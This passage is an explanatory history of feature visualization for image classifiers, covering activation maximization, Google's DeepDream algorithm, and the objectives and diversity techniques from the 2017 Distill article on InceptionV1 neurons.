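# Feature visualization at Google Brain, the Lucid library and the Distill journal

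## Image classifiers, neurons and activations

Feature visualization is a set of techniques for generating images that show what the parts of a neural network respond to. Between 2015 and 2019 a small group at Google, most of it in the Google Brain research team, developed these techniques on image classifiers, built an open-source library for them called Lucid, and published its main articles in Distill, an online journal with interactive figures. People wanted to see inside a classifier because its rules are learned in training rather than written by hand, and a good test score does not show which features it relies on. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) presented images generated for one network's "dumbbell" class, and the dumbbells had arms attached, perhaps because the network's training images never showed a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

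### From pixels to class scores

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for the strengths of red, green and blue. An image classifier is a function that takes those numbers and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "Labrador retriever" or "fireboat". In a neural network, the function is a long chain of simple steps called layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers from the previous set. Most of the classification happens in the hidden layers, which lie between the pixels and the class scores. Unlike the pixel values and scores, the numbers in these layers have no obvious meaning.

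Image classifiers of the 2010s consist mainly of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer holds a set of small detectors, and each detector is a block of weights that covers a small window of the layer's input, perhaps three positions wide and three high. To apply a detector at one place, the computer multiplies every number in the window by the matching weight, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. For detector z at position (x, y):

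a[x, y, z] = max(0, b_z + Σ w_z[i, j, c] · h[x+i, y+j, c])

Here h is the layer's input, b_z is the bias, and the sum runs over the offsets i and j inside the window and all input channels c. The result, a, is the activation.

A 3×3 detector for gray-scale images might have weights of +1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and −1 down the right, and no bias. On a patch of uniform gray, the products cancel and the activation is 0. On a patch with brightness 200 on the left and 50 on the right, the total is 600 − 150 = 450. On the mirror image of that patch, the total is −450, which the cut-off turns into 0. Of these three patches, the detector responds only to the one with a vertical edge that is bright on the left. The cut-off is called rectified linear activation, or ReLU. It matters because a stack of layers that only added and multiplied by fixed weights would be equivalent to a single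 weighted sum of the pixels, however deep the stack.

The network applies the same weights at every position, so a detector that picks up an edge in one corner picks it up in the others too. A channel is one detector applied at every position. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) pictures the output of a layer as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel. Each cell of the cube is one neuron, and the number in the cell is the neuron's activation. The activations of one channel across all positions form a map of where in the photograph that detector responded. An activation vector contains the activations of every channel at one position, and so lists everything the layer detected there. Some authors in this literature use "neuron" to mean one cell and others use it to mean the whole channel, and "unit" can mean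 either.

A pooling step between some of the layers shrinks the grid, usually by keeping only the largest number in each small window. A 3×3 window over the outputs of other 3×3 windows also covers a 5×5 area of the original. Later layers therefore have fewer positions, and each position draws on a larger part of the photograph. Mordvintsev and colleagues wrote that early layers usually respond to edges and corners, intermediate layers to shapes and components such as a door or a leaf, and the last layers to whole buildings and trees.

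An activation vector can also be treated as a point in space. If a layer has 500 channels, the 500 numbers at one position are the point's coordinates in 500 dimensions. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) uses the term "activation space" for the set of all possible combinations of neuron activations, and treats the individual neurons as its basis vectors, or axes. Two image patches whose vectors lie close together give the next layer almost the same numbers, so the network has little basis for treating them differently. A direction in the space is a mixture of channels in fixed proportions, and the dot product of an activation vector with that direction measures how strongly the patch activates the mixture. A single channel is a direction along one axis. The ReLU prevents any coordinate from being negative, so all the vectors lie in one corner of the space. The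 geometry doesn't guarantee that the axes mean more to a human observer than other directions do, and researchers have argued ever since about whether they do.

At the end of the chain the network turns the last cube into one number per class, the logit. *Feature Visualization* treats the logits as the evidence for each class. A function called softmax then turns them into probabilities:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

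where S_c is the logit of class c and the sum runs over all classes. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. If the second and third logits each drop by 3, the probability of the first class climbs to about 98 percent although its own logit has not moved. A probability always depends on the competition, and a logit does not. This difference comes up again when researchers have to choose which of the two to maximize.

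### The gradient with respect to the image

The whole network is a chain of sums, products and cut-offs, so calculus can be used to calculate how a small change to any pixel in a photo would affect any activation. For example, if the derivative of an activation with respect to a pixel's red value is 0.02, raising that red value by 1 raises the activation by about 0.02. A negative derivative means that lowering the red value would raise the activation. The gradient with respect to the input is the full list of these derivatives, one for every color value of every pixel.

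Nobody has to nudge the pixels one at a time to find it. An algorithm called backpropagation starts at the chosen activation and works back towards the image, multiplying derivatives layer by layer, and it delivers the entire gradient in a single pass. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this for the logit of a class. Near a given photograph I₀ they approximated the logit by a linear function of the image,

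S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b

where w is the gradient at I₀. A large entry in w marks a pixel that needs only a small change to move the score a lot. The approximation holds only close to I₀. Someone who wants to raise the score a long way has to take a small step along the gradient, compute a new gradient at the new image, and repeat, often hundreds of times.

Training also uses backpropagation, but to adjust the weights rather than the image. For a fixed photograph and its correct label, backpropagation computes the derivative of the error with respect to each weight, and each weight is then changed slightly to reduce the error. Training stops when the weights settle, after millions of photographs. Feature visualization keeps these trained weights fixed and adjusts the image. Nothing in this procedure keeps the image looking like a photograph, and much of the technical effort from 2009 onwards went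 into that problem.

### ImageNet and InceptionV1

The training photographs came from ImageNet, a collection of 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Its makers took the categories from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, gathered candidate images from search engines, and paid workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk to confirm what each image showed. From 2010, a yearly contest used a subset with 1000 classes. The version used from 2012 to 2014 had 1,281,167 training images, each with a single label. The labels are good, since the organizers found only five errors when they checked 1,500 test images by hand.

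Each label in this dataset names only the object in the photograph, so if a network develops a detector for ears or fur, it does so without being given labels for them. In 2012 the organizers replaced 90 of the classes with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120, so that the contest could also measure how well a classifier distinguishes similar classes. Detectors for small differences between dogs would help a network tell a Siberian husky from an Eskimo dog, and dogs appear very often in the images that the Google group generated.

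*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes the network now usually called InceptionV1. The team took the name Inception partly from an internet meme, "we need to go deeper", and entered the 2014 contest as GoogLeNet, a reference to Yann LeCun's early network LeNet 5. Their entry won the classification contest with a top-5 error of 6.67 percent, meaning that for 6.67 percent of the test images the correct label was not among the five highest-scoring classes. The runner-up had 7.32 percent, and the winner two years earlier had 16.4 percent. To reduce the error, the entry averaged seven networks over 144 crops of each image. Feature visualization examines a single network, and one network with one crop had an error of 10.07 percent on the validation images. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, gives a winning error of 2.25 percent for 2017,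 when the organizers retired the classification contest. The Google group still used InceptionV1 for most of its work because its neurons seemed unusually easy to interpret.

InceptionV1 takes in an image of 224×224 pixels. It has 22 layers with weights: three ordinary convolutional layers, then nine blocks that count as two layers each, and a final layer that computes the logits. In the naming scheme of Lucid the first three are conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2, and the nine blocks run from mixed3a to mixed5b. The digit changes wherever a pooling step halves the width and height of the grid. Multiplying out the sizes that Szegedy and colleagues published gives the number of activations in each block for one image:

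| Block | Positions | Channels | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 28×28 | 256 | 200,704 |
| mixed3b | 28×28 | 480 | 376,320 |
| mixed4a | 14×14 | 512 | 100,352 |
| mixed4b | 14×14 | 512 | 100,352 |
| mixed4c | 14×14 | 512 | 100,352 |
| mixed4d | 14×14 | 528 | 103,488 |
| mixed4e | 14×14 | 832 | 163,072 |
| mixed5a | 7×7 | 832 | 40,768 |
| mixed5b | 7×7 | 1024 | 50,176 |

The "mixed" in the names refers to the design of the blocks. Each block runs detectors with 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 windows and a pooling branch in parallel on the same input, then stacks the results into one cube. As Birchfield explains, this means a layer is not limited to one window size.

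Mixed4d has 528 channels, of which 112 come from the 1×1 detectors, 288 from the 3×3, 64 from the 5×5 and 64 from the pooling branch. The block's input has 512 channels, so a 3×3 detector over all of them would need 9 × 512 = 4,608 weights. To save computation, the block first uses 1×1 detectors to reduce the 512 channels to 144, so each 3×3 detector needs only 9 × 144 = 1,296 weights.

The mixed4d layer has a 14 × 14 grid of positions spaced 16 pixels apart, although each position draws on a much wider area of the image. A photograph of a Labrador therefore produces 196 activation vectors of 528 numbers each. If the dog's ear is in the upper left, the vectors there should reflect it somehow. But the channels are identified only by index numbers, so reading all 103,488 activations would reveal almost nothing about the ear.

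The network averages each of mixed5b's 1024 channels over the 49 positions, which discards the remaining information about the image's layout. It then computes each of the 1000 logits as a weighted sum of the 1024 averages, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. During training, Szegedy and colleagues also attached two small extra classifiers to earlier layers, mixed4a and mixed4d, hoping these would push the middle of the network towards features that separate the classes well. They removed both after training.

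### Visualization and attribution

*Feature Visualization* distinguishes the two main questions that researchers were asking about such networks by 2017. The first is what a unit responds to in general, which feature visualization addresses by generating examples. The second is what in a particular image caused a particular output, which attribution methods address. The terminology was still unsettled, and some earlier papers had used "feature visualization" for what is now called attribution.

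Feature visualization and attribution both start from the input gradient, which is one reason they are easy to confuse. Simonyan and colleagues did both in a single paper. To visualize a class, they started with a blank image and followed the gradient of the class score step by step until they had a picture of what the network associates with the class. For attribution, they computed the gradient once, at a real photograph, and displayed the size of its entries as a map of the pixels to which the score was most sensitive. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues also applied attribution to hidden layers, to estimate how much a given position or channel contributed to a logit.

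In the Labrador example, a visualization of one channel in mixed4d might show floppy ears. That image would be the same for any photograph, so it doesn't show whether ears affected the label "Labrador retriever" for this one. An attribution method might find that one channel contributed most to that label, but identify the channel only by its number.

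## DeepDream and the work it built on, 2009 to 2016

### Maximizing a unit before Google

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted to display what a unit computes in any layer of a network. In the first layer this is easy, because the weights can be plotted as a picture. For later layers, one option is to collect the real images that activate the unit most, but then someone has to decide how many to keep and work out what they have in common, and perhaps only part of each image matters. The team therefore searched all possible inputs instead of existing ones:

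x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the unit's activation for the image x, with the network's weights held fixed. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is a constant. Erhan and colleagues called this method activation maximization and believed it was new. The 2019 survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* also credits them with introducing it.

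Without the constraint on the image's norm, there might be no maximum. A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum w·x plus a bias, so raising the contrast of a suitable image raises the activation without limit. With the norm fixed at ρ, the best input is ρw/‖w‖, which is a picture of the weights. Later layers have no such formula, so the team started from random pixels, took gradient steps, and rescaled the image after each step to the average norm of the training images.

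They tried this on two kinds of network that learn without labels, using 28×28 images of handwritten digits and 12×12 patches of nature photographs. Some third-layer units trained on digits produced shapes resembling malformed digits, while units trained on the patches produced gratings and corners. To the team's surprise, starting from nine random points mostly led to the same picture for a given unit. But with patches of 20×20 pixels, still far smaller than the 224×224 images InceptionV1 takes, the search no longer settled on a single maximum. The team suspected that the method had worked because their images were so simple.

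Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to an ImageNet classifier in 2013. Since their network had learned from labels, they knew which output unit belonged to which class. They replaced the fixed norm with a penalty and searched for

arg max S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c is the logit of class c and λ sets the weight of the penalty. They also tried maximizing the probability, but the images were less distinct. The pictures contained recognizable parts, such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, often with several aspects of a class mixed together in one image.

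In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed that an image can score highly for a class without resembling it. They used a version of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and adjusted images along the gradient of a class probability until that probability reached 99.99 percent. Most of the resulting images were unrecognizable. A penalty like Simonyan's made them easier to recognize but slightly lowered the probability.

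The team also generated images without using gradients. Their evolutionary algorithm changed images at random and kept the highest-scoring one for each class. When it changed pixels independently, the results looked like television static, yet for 45 of the 1,000 classes it found images to which the network gave a probability of at least 99 percent. A second version evolved small functions that compute a pixel's color from its position, which tends to produce regular patterns. After 5,000 generations, the median probability across the classes was 88 percent. Many of these patterns contained a distinguishing feature of the class without the object itself, such as red stitching on white for "baseball".

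Nguyen and colleagues argued that this happens because a classifier learns to divide images among classes but not to judge how likely an image is to occur, so the region it assigns to "baseball" can extend far beyond photographs of baseballs. This is a serious problem for activation maximization, because the input with the highest activation may look nothing like the inputs that activate the unit in normal use. The researchers also found that many of the patterns repeated one element, and that deleting the extra copies often lowered the score a little. They took this as a sign that the network had learned parts and textures rather than the overall structure of objects.

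All three went on to argue, with two new co-authors, that the search may simply have lacked good constraints. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, maximized units in every layer of a network close to AlexNet, using the update

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

where a is the unit's activation, η is the step size and r is an operation that makes the image slightly more regular. They tested four such operations: shrinking all the pixel values, blurring the image, setting the faintest pixels to zero, and setting the pixels with the least influence on the activation to zero. After looking at the results of 300 random combinations of settings, they chose four that complemented each other, each of which used two of the operations.

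Visualizations of the output units now showed recognizable gorillas and beetles, and some of the beetles had coherent structure more than 100 pixels across. Those of hidden units showed wheels, eyes, faces and bottles. The team picked the most interpretable examples for the main figures but also published images for every channel.

Generating images could reveal responses that collecting training images missed. The nine training images that most activated one channel, for example, all showed dog faces. The channel also responded to flowers on a blanket in front of a webcam, and the generated images partly showed flowers. Later researchers would call such a unit polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

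### The Inceptionism post

On 18 June 2015, Alexander Mordvintsev and Mike Tyka, software engineers at Google, and Chris Olah, an intern there, published *Inceptionism* on Google's research blog. They began with the established method of starting from an image of random noise and gradually changing it to raise the network's score for "banana". This worked badly until they required the image to have statistics similar to those of photographs, such as correlations between neighboring pixels. They were surprised that a network trained only to tell classes apart contained so much of the information needed to generate images. Yosinski and colleagues reached much the same conclusion in their paper that month.

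The post's best-known example is its images of dumbbells with arms attached. The team concluded that the network had failed to separate the dumbbell from the person lifting it, and that visualization could help people correct such mistakes.

The inference is reasonable, but the images support only part of it. They suggest that arms raise the dumbbell score, but they do not show that the network would miss a dumbbell lying on the floor. The team was also only guessing that the training photographs never showed a dumbbell on its own. The post does not include a count of the arms in those photographs, which would have tested the guess, or scores for photographs of dumbbells without arms, which would have tested whether the network could recognize them.

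In the technique that made the post famous, the team gave the network an ordinary photograph, picked a layer, and changed the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer had detected, without aiming at any particular class. If a cloud slightly activated bird detectors, the change made the cloud more birdlike, which activated the detectors more on the next pass, until a detailed bird appeared in the sky. Choosing an early layer added strokes and simple ornaments, and choosing a later one added whole objects. The photograph influenced which objects appeared, with towers and pagodas filling horizons and birds and insects filling leaves. So did the training data. A network trained mostly on pictures of animals turned clouds into hybrids that the team labeled "Pig-Snail" and "Camel-Bird".

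Arthur I. Miller's article *DeepDream*, adapted from his book *The Artist in the Machine*, traces the technique to the night of 18 May 2015. Mordvintsev was working in Zurich on SafeSearch, which keeps spam and pornography out of search results, and studying neural networks on the side. Unable to sleep, he wrote the code and ran it on a picture of a cat. In the output, the cat had extra eyes on its head and haunches and doglike features all over its body. At about two in the morning he posted his results on an internal Google site, where colleagues in California, who were still at work, quickly shared them.

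Erhan and Simonyan had already held a network's connections fixed and let the image change, which Miller describes as the great idea behind DeepDream. Unlike them, Mordvintsev started from a photograph and maximized the response of a whole layer rather than one chosen unit.

### The DeepDream algorithm

Google released the code two weeks after the post, under the name DeepDream. The notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, runs on Caffe, an open-source library for neural networks, and uses InceptionV1 by default. Its objective is half the sum of the squared activations in the chosen layer:

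E = ½ Σ a_i²

The sum runs over every channel at every position. The derivative of E with respect to an activation is the activation itself, so the code can copy the layer's activations and use them as the starting gradient for backpropagation. The notebook describes the objective as the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. The difference has no effect, because both gradients point in the same direction and the code then rescales the gradient's length.

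With the default settings and the notebook's photograph of clouds, which measures 1024×575 pixels, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a layer. The default is mixed4c, which has 512 channels. InceptionV1's convolutional layers accept images larger than 224×224, and at full size this photograph gives 36×64 positions, or about 1.18 million activations.
2. Make three smaller copies of the photograph, each 1.4 times smaller than the last. The four versions are about 373, 522, 731 and 1024 pixels wide. The notebook calls these scales octaves.
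3. Start with the smallest version. Shift it by a random amount of up to 32 pixels in each direction, with pixels that leave one edge re-entering at the opposite edge. The shifts help suppress noise.
4. Run the network up to the chosen layer, then backpropagate the activations to get the gradient of E with respect to the pixels.
5. Divide the gradient by its mean absolute value, multiply it by 1.5 and add it to the image. Each color value then changes by 1.5 on average, on a scale from 0 to 255, however large or small the raw gradient was.
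6. Undo the shift and cut off any values outside the valid range. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the image has had ten updates.
7. Subtract the original small photograph from the result, which leaves only the added detail. Enlarge this detail, add it to the next larger version of the photograph, and start again at step 3. Stop after the largest version.

Only the added detail is enlarged, so the photograph itself stays sharp. The scales also control the size of the objects, because a detector covers a fixed number of pixels, which is a larger share of a small picture than of a big one. A dog's face that forms at the smallest scale ends up about 2.7 times as wide in the final image, and later rounds can add smaller faces on top of it.

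To make a video, the notebook crops 2.5 percent from each edge of the output, enlarges the rest to full size and runs the procedure again. After 100 rounds, the frame corresponds to an area of the original photograph only about 6 pixels wide, so nearly everything in it comes from the network. Random noise works equally well as a starting point. Some patterns came up more often than others. According to the notebook, this may be because the process has "basins of attraction", patterns towards which many different starting images drift.

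A user can also steer the process with a second photograph, such as one of flowers. At each position in the image being changed, the code finds the activation vector from the flower photograph that has the largest dot product with the image's own activation vector, then changes the image to increase that dot product. This gives the output a flowery style without retraining the network.

### One step on a two-unit layer

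A tiny example shows why squaring the activations favors whatever is already strong. Take an image with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a layer with two units that respond to opposite patterns:

bird = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)
fish = max(0, 2x₂ − x₁)

If the image is (3, 2), the bird unit has an activation of 4 and the fish unit has an activation of 1. The gradient of the bird unit with respect to the pixels is (2, −1), and that of the fish unit is (−1, 2). By the chain rule, the gradient of E is the sum of these two, each multiplied by the unit's own activation:

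4 · (2, −1) + 1 · (−1, 2) = (7, −2)

The bird unit therefore has four times as much influence on the step as the fish unit. Moving the image by 0.05 times this gradient, without DeepDream's rescaling, gives (3.35, 1.9). If the objective summed the activations without squaring them, the units would have equal weight, the gradient would be (1, 1), and the same step size would give (3.05, 2.05).

| | Bird unit | Fish unit |
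|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 4 | 1 |
| After a step on the squared objective | 4.8 | 0.45 |
| After a step on the plain sum | 4.05 | 1.05 |

The squared objective increases the bird unit's activation and reduces the fish unit's. A second step raises the bird unit to 5.91 and pushes the fish unit's total below zero, so the ReLU outputs 0. From then on, the fish unit contributes nothing to the gradient, and the image becomes more birdlike. With the plain sum, both units gain the same amount.

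The fish unit's activation falls here because raising the two units' activations requires opposite changes to the same pixels. If the units depended on separate pixels and had gradients of equal length, both activations would grow, the bird unit's four times as fast. According to *cnn-vis*, an independent implementation of the technique, any function that rises faster than linearly should in principle work in place of squaring, because its slope, and so the unit's influence, increases with the activation.

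### From research tool to art and back

By the end of June, both artists and programmers had sent the group questions. The group released the code on 1 July. In *DeepDream*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) invited people to supply their own images and choose the layer, the number of steps and the amount of zoom, and suggested sharing the results with the tag #deepdream. When Google announced *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* in 2018, it wrote that the released code "grew into a small art movement".

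Much of the early work with DeepDream explored its settings. *Deepdream prototypes* (2015), a series on the artist Gene Kogan's website, applies the code to paintings by Klimt and Monet and to photographs of temples in Burma, and includes animations that zoom in while switching between layers. *Neural synthesis, feature visualization, and DeepDream notes*, a guide for artists, describes how Tyka used masks to optimize different channels in different parts of a picture. In February 2016, Tyka exhibited three large works in a show of neural network art at Gray Area in San Francisco. Some of the images evolved by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had already been accepted for a competition at the University of Wyoming Art Museum.

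DeepDream is limited as a way of studying a network because it maximizes an entire layer. An eye in the output could come from any of hundreds of channels, or from several together, so the images show roughly what kind of feature a layer detects but not what any single unit does. The refinements that proved useful for research returned to maximizing one class or one channel at a time, while keeping much of the DeepDream code.

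*Notebook example of how to generate class visualizations with Caffe*, by Audun Øygard (auduno), adapted Google's notebook in 2015 to generate images for all 1000 ImageNet classes, with help from changes by Kyle McDonald. Øygard's main addition was blurring. *Feature Visualization* credits him with blurring the gradient, although the code in *deepdraw mixing classes* blurs the image itself after each step. In *Drawing with GoogLeNet* (2015), he used the method to draw a gorilla that seems to play a French horn by placing two classes side by side, and he noted that he was showing the best of many attempts.

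Øygard then moved on to hidden units. For *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016), he visualized the last of the five convolutional layers in VGG-S and got fairly clear images. He counted about 50 dog-related units among the layer's 512, but only one that clearly detected cats. In mixed4c of InceptionV1, the same method produced the distorted animals that DeepDream users called "puppyslugs", with a recognizable center and random detail around the edges. Øygard suspected that the network's depth was the cause, because each layer discards details such as pose and lighting, which a search that works backwards must fill in again at every layer, without coordination between the layers. Depth can't be the whole explanation, since the Google group later obtained much clearer images from the same network.

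Tyka replaced Øygard's blur with a bilateral filter, which removes noise but preserves edges. The images in his *Class visualization with bilateral filters* (2016), all made with InceptionV1, include a tarantula, a pelican and an artichoke. Tyka credits Øygard and McDonald with the idea of using filters this way.

Mordvintsev introduced his own refinement in a 2016 notebook for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. He modified the gradient rather than filtering the image. Before each step, he split the gradient into coarse and fine detail and adjusted the strength of each level. The notebook's description, which the GitHub user bapoczos reproduces in *deep-dream-tensorflow*, includes a promise of "smooth and colorful visuals at low cost" and a list of galleries of individual channels from InceptionV1 and another network, VGG16. Mordvintsev found that this normalization radically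 changed the images of single neurons. He, Olah and Ludwig Schubert developed the idea further in *Feature Visualization*, and all the article's experiments ran on code Mordvintsev had written.

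## Choosing what to visualize, 2017

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert published *Feature Visualization* on 7 November 2017, with an appendix of images for every channel of InceptionV1 from mixed3a to mixed5b. The first half of the article covers which number to maximize and how much a viewer can conclude from the resulting image, and the second half covers how to suppress noise.

### Five objectives

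The number that the optimization raises is its objective. The article lists five, from a single cell of the activation cube to the final probability:

| Objective | What it covers | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One channel at one position | a[x, y, z] |
| Channel | One channel at every position | Σ a[x, y, z] over x, y |
| Layer (DeepDream) | Every channel at every position | Σ a[x, y, z]² over x, y, z |
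| Class logit | The evidence for class k | S_k |
| Class probability | Class k in competition with the others | P_k |

The group used the channel objective for most of its images. In mixed3a, each position depends on a small part of the image, so this objective fills the picture with one repeated texture. By mixed4c, the features are complex enough that the *Feature Visualization* appendix often recommends the neuron objective, which raises the activation at only one position. Lucent, a later PyTorch version of Lucid, uses the center position by default.

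### Logits and probabilities

To visualize a whole class, one can maximize either its logit or its probability. The group got better images from logits, as had Simonyan and colleagues, who gave what became the standard explanation: a class's probability also rises when the scores of other classes fall. The derivatives show how strong this effect is. For the logarithm of the probability,

∇ log P_c = (1 − P_c) ∇S_c − Σ_{k≠c} P_k ∇S_k

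where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The first term raises the logit of class c, and the second lowers the logits of its rivals, with most weight on the most probable rival. All the probabilities add up to 1, so the rivals together always get as much weight as the class itself. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 0.33 for the first class and −0.24 and −0.09 for the other two. The image can therefore reach a high probability for "Labrador retriever" partly by losing whatever resembles other dogs.

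The group doubted that this was the whole explanation, and suggested that the softmax function might simply be hard to optimize through. The gradient of P_c is P_c times the gradient above, so a class that starts at a probability of 0.001 gets a gradient a thousand times smaller. Researchers who study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them, get around this by working with the logarithm:

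log P_c = S_c − log Σ_k exp(S_k)

The group tried this and found it no better than the raw probability. This may have been a weak test, because the gradients of P_c and log P_c point in the same direction and differ only in length, and Adam, the group's usual optimizer, adapts its steps to the recent size of the gradient.

*DAM* (2024) compares all three objectives for a classifier of 3D shapes. On a measure of how representative and varied the generated shapes were, where 1 is the minimum, the probability scored 1.134 and its logarithm 1.781. The logit also did badly. Optimizing either the probability or its logarithm lowers the logits of rival classes, so this effect cannot explain why the probability did worse than its logarithm. However, the logarithm produced a successful shape in only 61.5 percent of attempts, compared with 99.7 percent for the probability. The method also relies on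 a diffusion model, a kind of generative network, and the Google group had already noted that the probability can work well when a generative model keeps the images realistic.

One drawback of maximizing the logit for "hartebeest" is that it is likely to raise the logit for "impala" too, perhaps even higher, because the two antelopes look alike. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* therefore recommends maximizing the probability or its logarithm to see what is unique to a class. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) saw the same effect in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, where their network labeled some images generated for "grocery store" as "custard apple" or "fig". Many researchers still prefer logits, and *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) repeats Simonyan's reason for the choice.

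### Generating images or searching for them

All five objectives can also rank real photographs, which contain no optimization noise. The group's main argument for generating images instead is that optimization separates what causes a unit to fire from what merely appears alongside the cause. If a unit's top photographs all show a bird on a branch, the unit could be detecting the bird or the branch. Optimization adds only what raises the activation, so a branch that contributes nothing should not appear.

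*Feature Visualization* illustrates this with four units in mixed4a. The photographs that activate unit 6 most strongly suggest that it detects baseballs, but the generated image suggests stripes. Unit 240 might detect animal faces or just snouts, unit 453 clouds or fluffiness in general, and unit 492 buildings or the sky around them. The captions are phrased as questions, and the pictures alone don't answer them. The generated image for unit 6 shows that a striped pattern can activate it strongly. The obvious next step would be to test the unit on photographs of striped objects other than baseballs.

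Optimization is also more flexible. A researcher can ask how an image would have to change for a second unit to fire as well, or follow a feature as it develops during training. A fixed dataset may not contain the images needed to answer such questions.

Dataset examples show variety better than optimized images do, and they cover the whole range of a unit's responses. For unit 492, the article shows photographs whose activations are the lowest, slightly negative, slightly positive and the highest, measured before the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Optimization usually produces only the two extremes. If a unit responds to several kinds of thing, an optimized image may show only one of them, and a new random start often gives much the same image, as in Erhan's experiments.

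### The diversity term

Two earlier teams had used photographs to make optimization produce more varied images. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, clustered the photographs of a class by their activations in a late layer. While generating an image, they let the gradient pass only through the units typical of one cluster, which gave them separate images for different angles, scales and colors of the same object. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class into ten clusters, averaged the 15 photographs nearest the center of each, and started a separate optimization from each average. For "grocery store", the resulting images showed rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and the storefront seen from the parking lot.

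The Google group's method needs no photographs. It optimizes several images at once and adds a term to the objective that penalizes them for being alike. Mordvintsev introduced the idea and Olah refined it. To compare two images, the group borrowed the Gram matrix from style transfer, a technique for repainting one picture in the style of another. Each entry of the matrix measures how strongly two channels i and j are active at the same positions:

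G[i, j] = Σ_{x,y} a[x, y, i] · a[x, y, j]

The diversity term is the negative cosine similarity of these matrices, summed over all pairs of images m and n:

C = − Σ_m Σ_{n≠m} (vec(G_m) · vec(G_n)) / (‖vec(G_m)‖ ‖vec(G_n)‖)

Here vec(G) is the matrix written out as one long list of numbers. The optimization maximizes C together with the usual objective.

Take a layer with two channels and two positions. In the first image, channel 1 has activations of 2 and 1 at the two positions, and channel 2 has 0 and 1. In the second image, channel 1 has 1 and 0, and channel 2 has 1 and 2. The Gram matrices are

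G₁ = [5 1; 1 1] and G₂ = [1 1; 1 5]

As lists, they are (5, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 5). Their dot product is 5 + 1 + 1 + 5 = 12, and each has a length of √28, so their cosine similarity is 12/28, or about 0.43. The sum counts the pair twice, which makes C about −0.86. Two identical images would give −2, and two images that activated entirely different channels would give 0.

Swapping the two positions in an image leaves its Gram matrix unchanged, and doubling all the activations leaves the cosine unchanged. Two images therefore count as different only if they differ in which channels are active or in which are active together, not if the same object has merely moved or become more intense.

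In some cases the extra images changed how the group interpreted a unit. The single optimized image for unit 143 in mixed4a shows two eyes and edges that curve downwards, so the unit appears to detect the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of the images had no eyes and one had edges curving upwards. The group concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur texture. The dataset examples broadly supported this, and included a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur. For unit 9 in mixed5a, the images made with the diversity term showed several types of ball.

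The group acknowledged that the pressure to differ can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, and separate images in unnatural ways. For the ball unit, ideally one image would show a soccer ball and another a tennis ball, but the images did not divide so neatly. The group thought that clustering photographs, as Wei's team had done, might split such features more naturally but might be less useful for predicting how a network behaves on other data. It also said it had little understanding of which form of the term works best. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* raises the related question of how different the images should be, and by what measure.

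Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, used the same basic idea to find which changes to an image do not affect a unit's response. They searched for images that all activate a unit strongly but differ from one another as much as possible. They found that some units in early layers of the network VGG-19 were almost completely insensitive to phase, which is roughly the position of the light and dark bands in a pattern.

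### Cats, foxes and cars

Fur and balls are coherent ideas, but unit 55 in mixed4e is harder to describe because its diverse images show cats, foxes and cars. The group took units like this as evidence that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network. Researchers later argued over what causes such polysemantic neurons.

Yosinski's team had already found a channel that responded to both dog faces and flowers. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* describes how common such mixtures are at each depth. Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts start to appear in mixed4d. In mixed4e, many neurons either distinguish particular animal species or respond to several concepts, though the concepts usually look alike. One neuron responds to both sombreros and satellite dishes, and another to turtle shells and fretted instruments. Most images in mixed5b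 are "nonsensical collages", and the neurons no longer seem to match meaningful ideas.

Some of these mixtures may seem strange only because English has no word for the shape that a sombrero and a satellite dish share. A mixture of cat faces and car bodies is harder to explain this way. The diversity term can introduce unrelated objects, so the generated cars alone would be weak evidence, and the appendix advises checking the diverse images together with the dataset examples.

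### Adding and interpolating neurons

If single neurons are the wrong units, combinations of neurons might be better. A combination is a direction in activation space, and the optimization can maximize it just as it can a single channel. The simplest combination adds two channels in equal proportions. When the group added a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics, the optimization produced a black-and-white mosaic. The article compares this to arithmetic on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words.

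Interpolation changes the proportions gradually:

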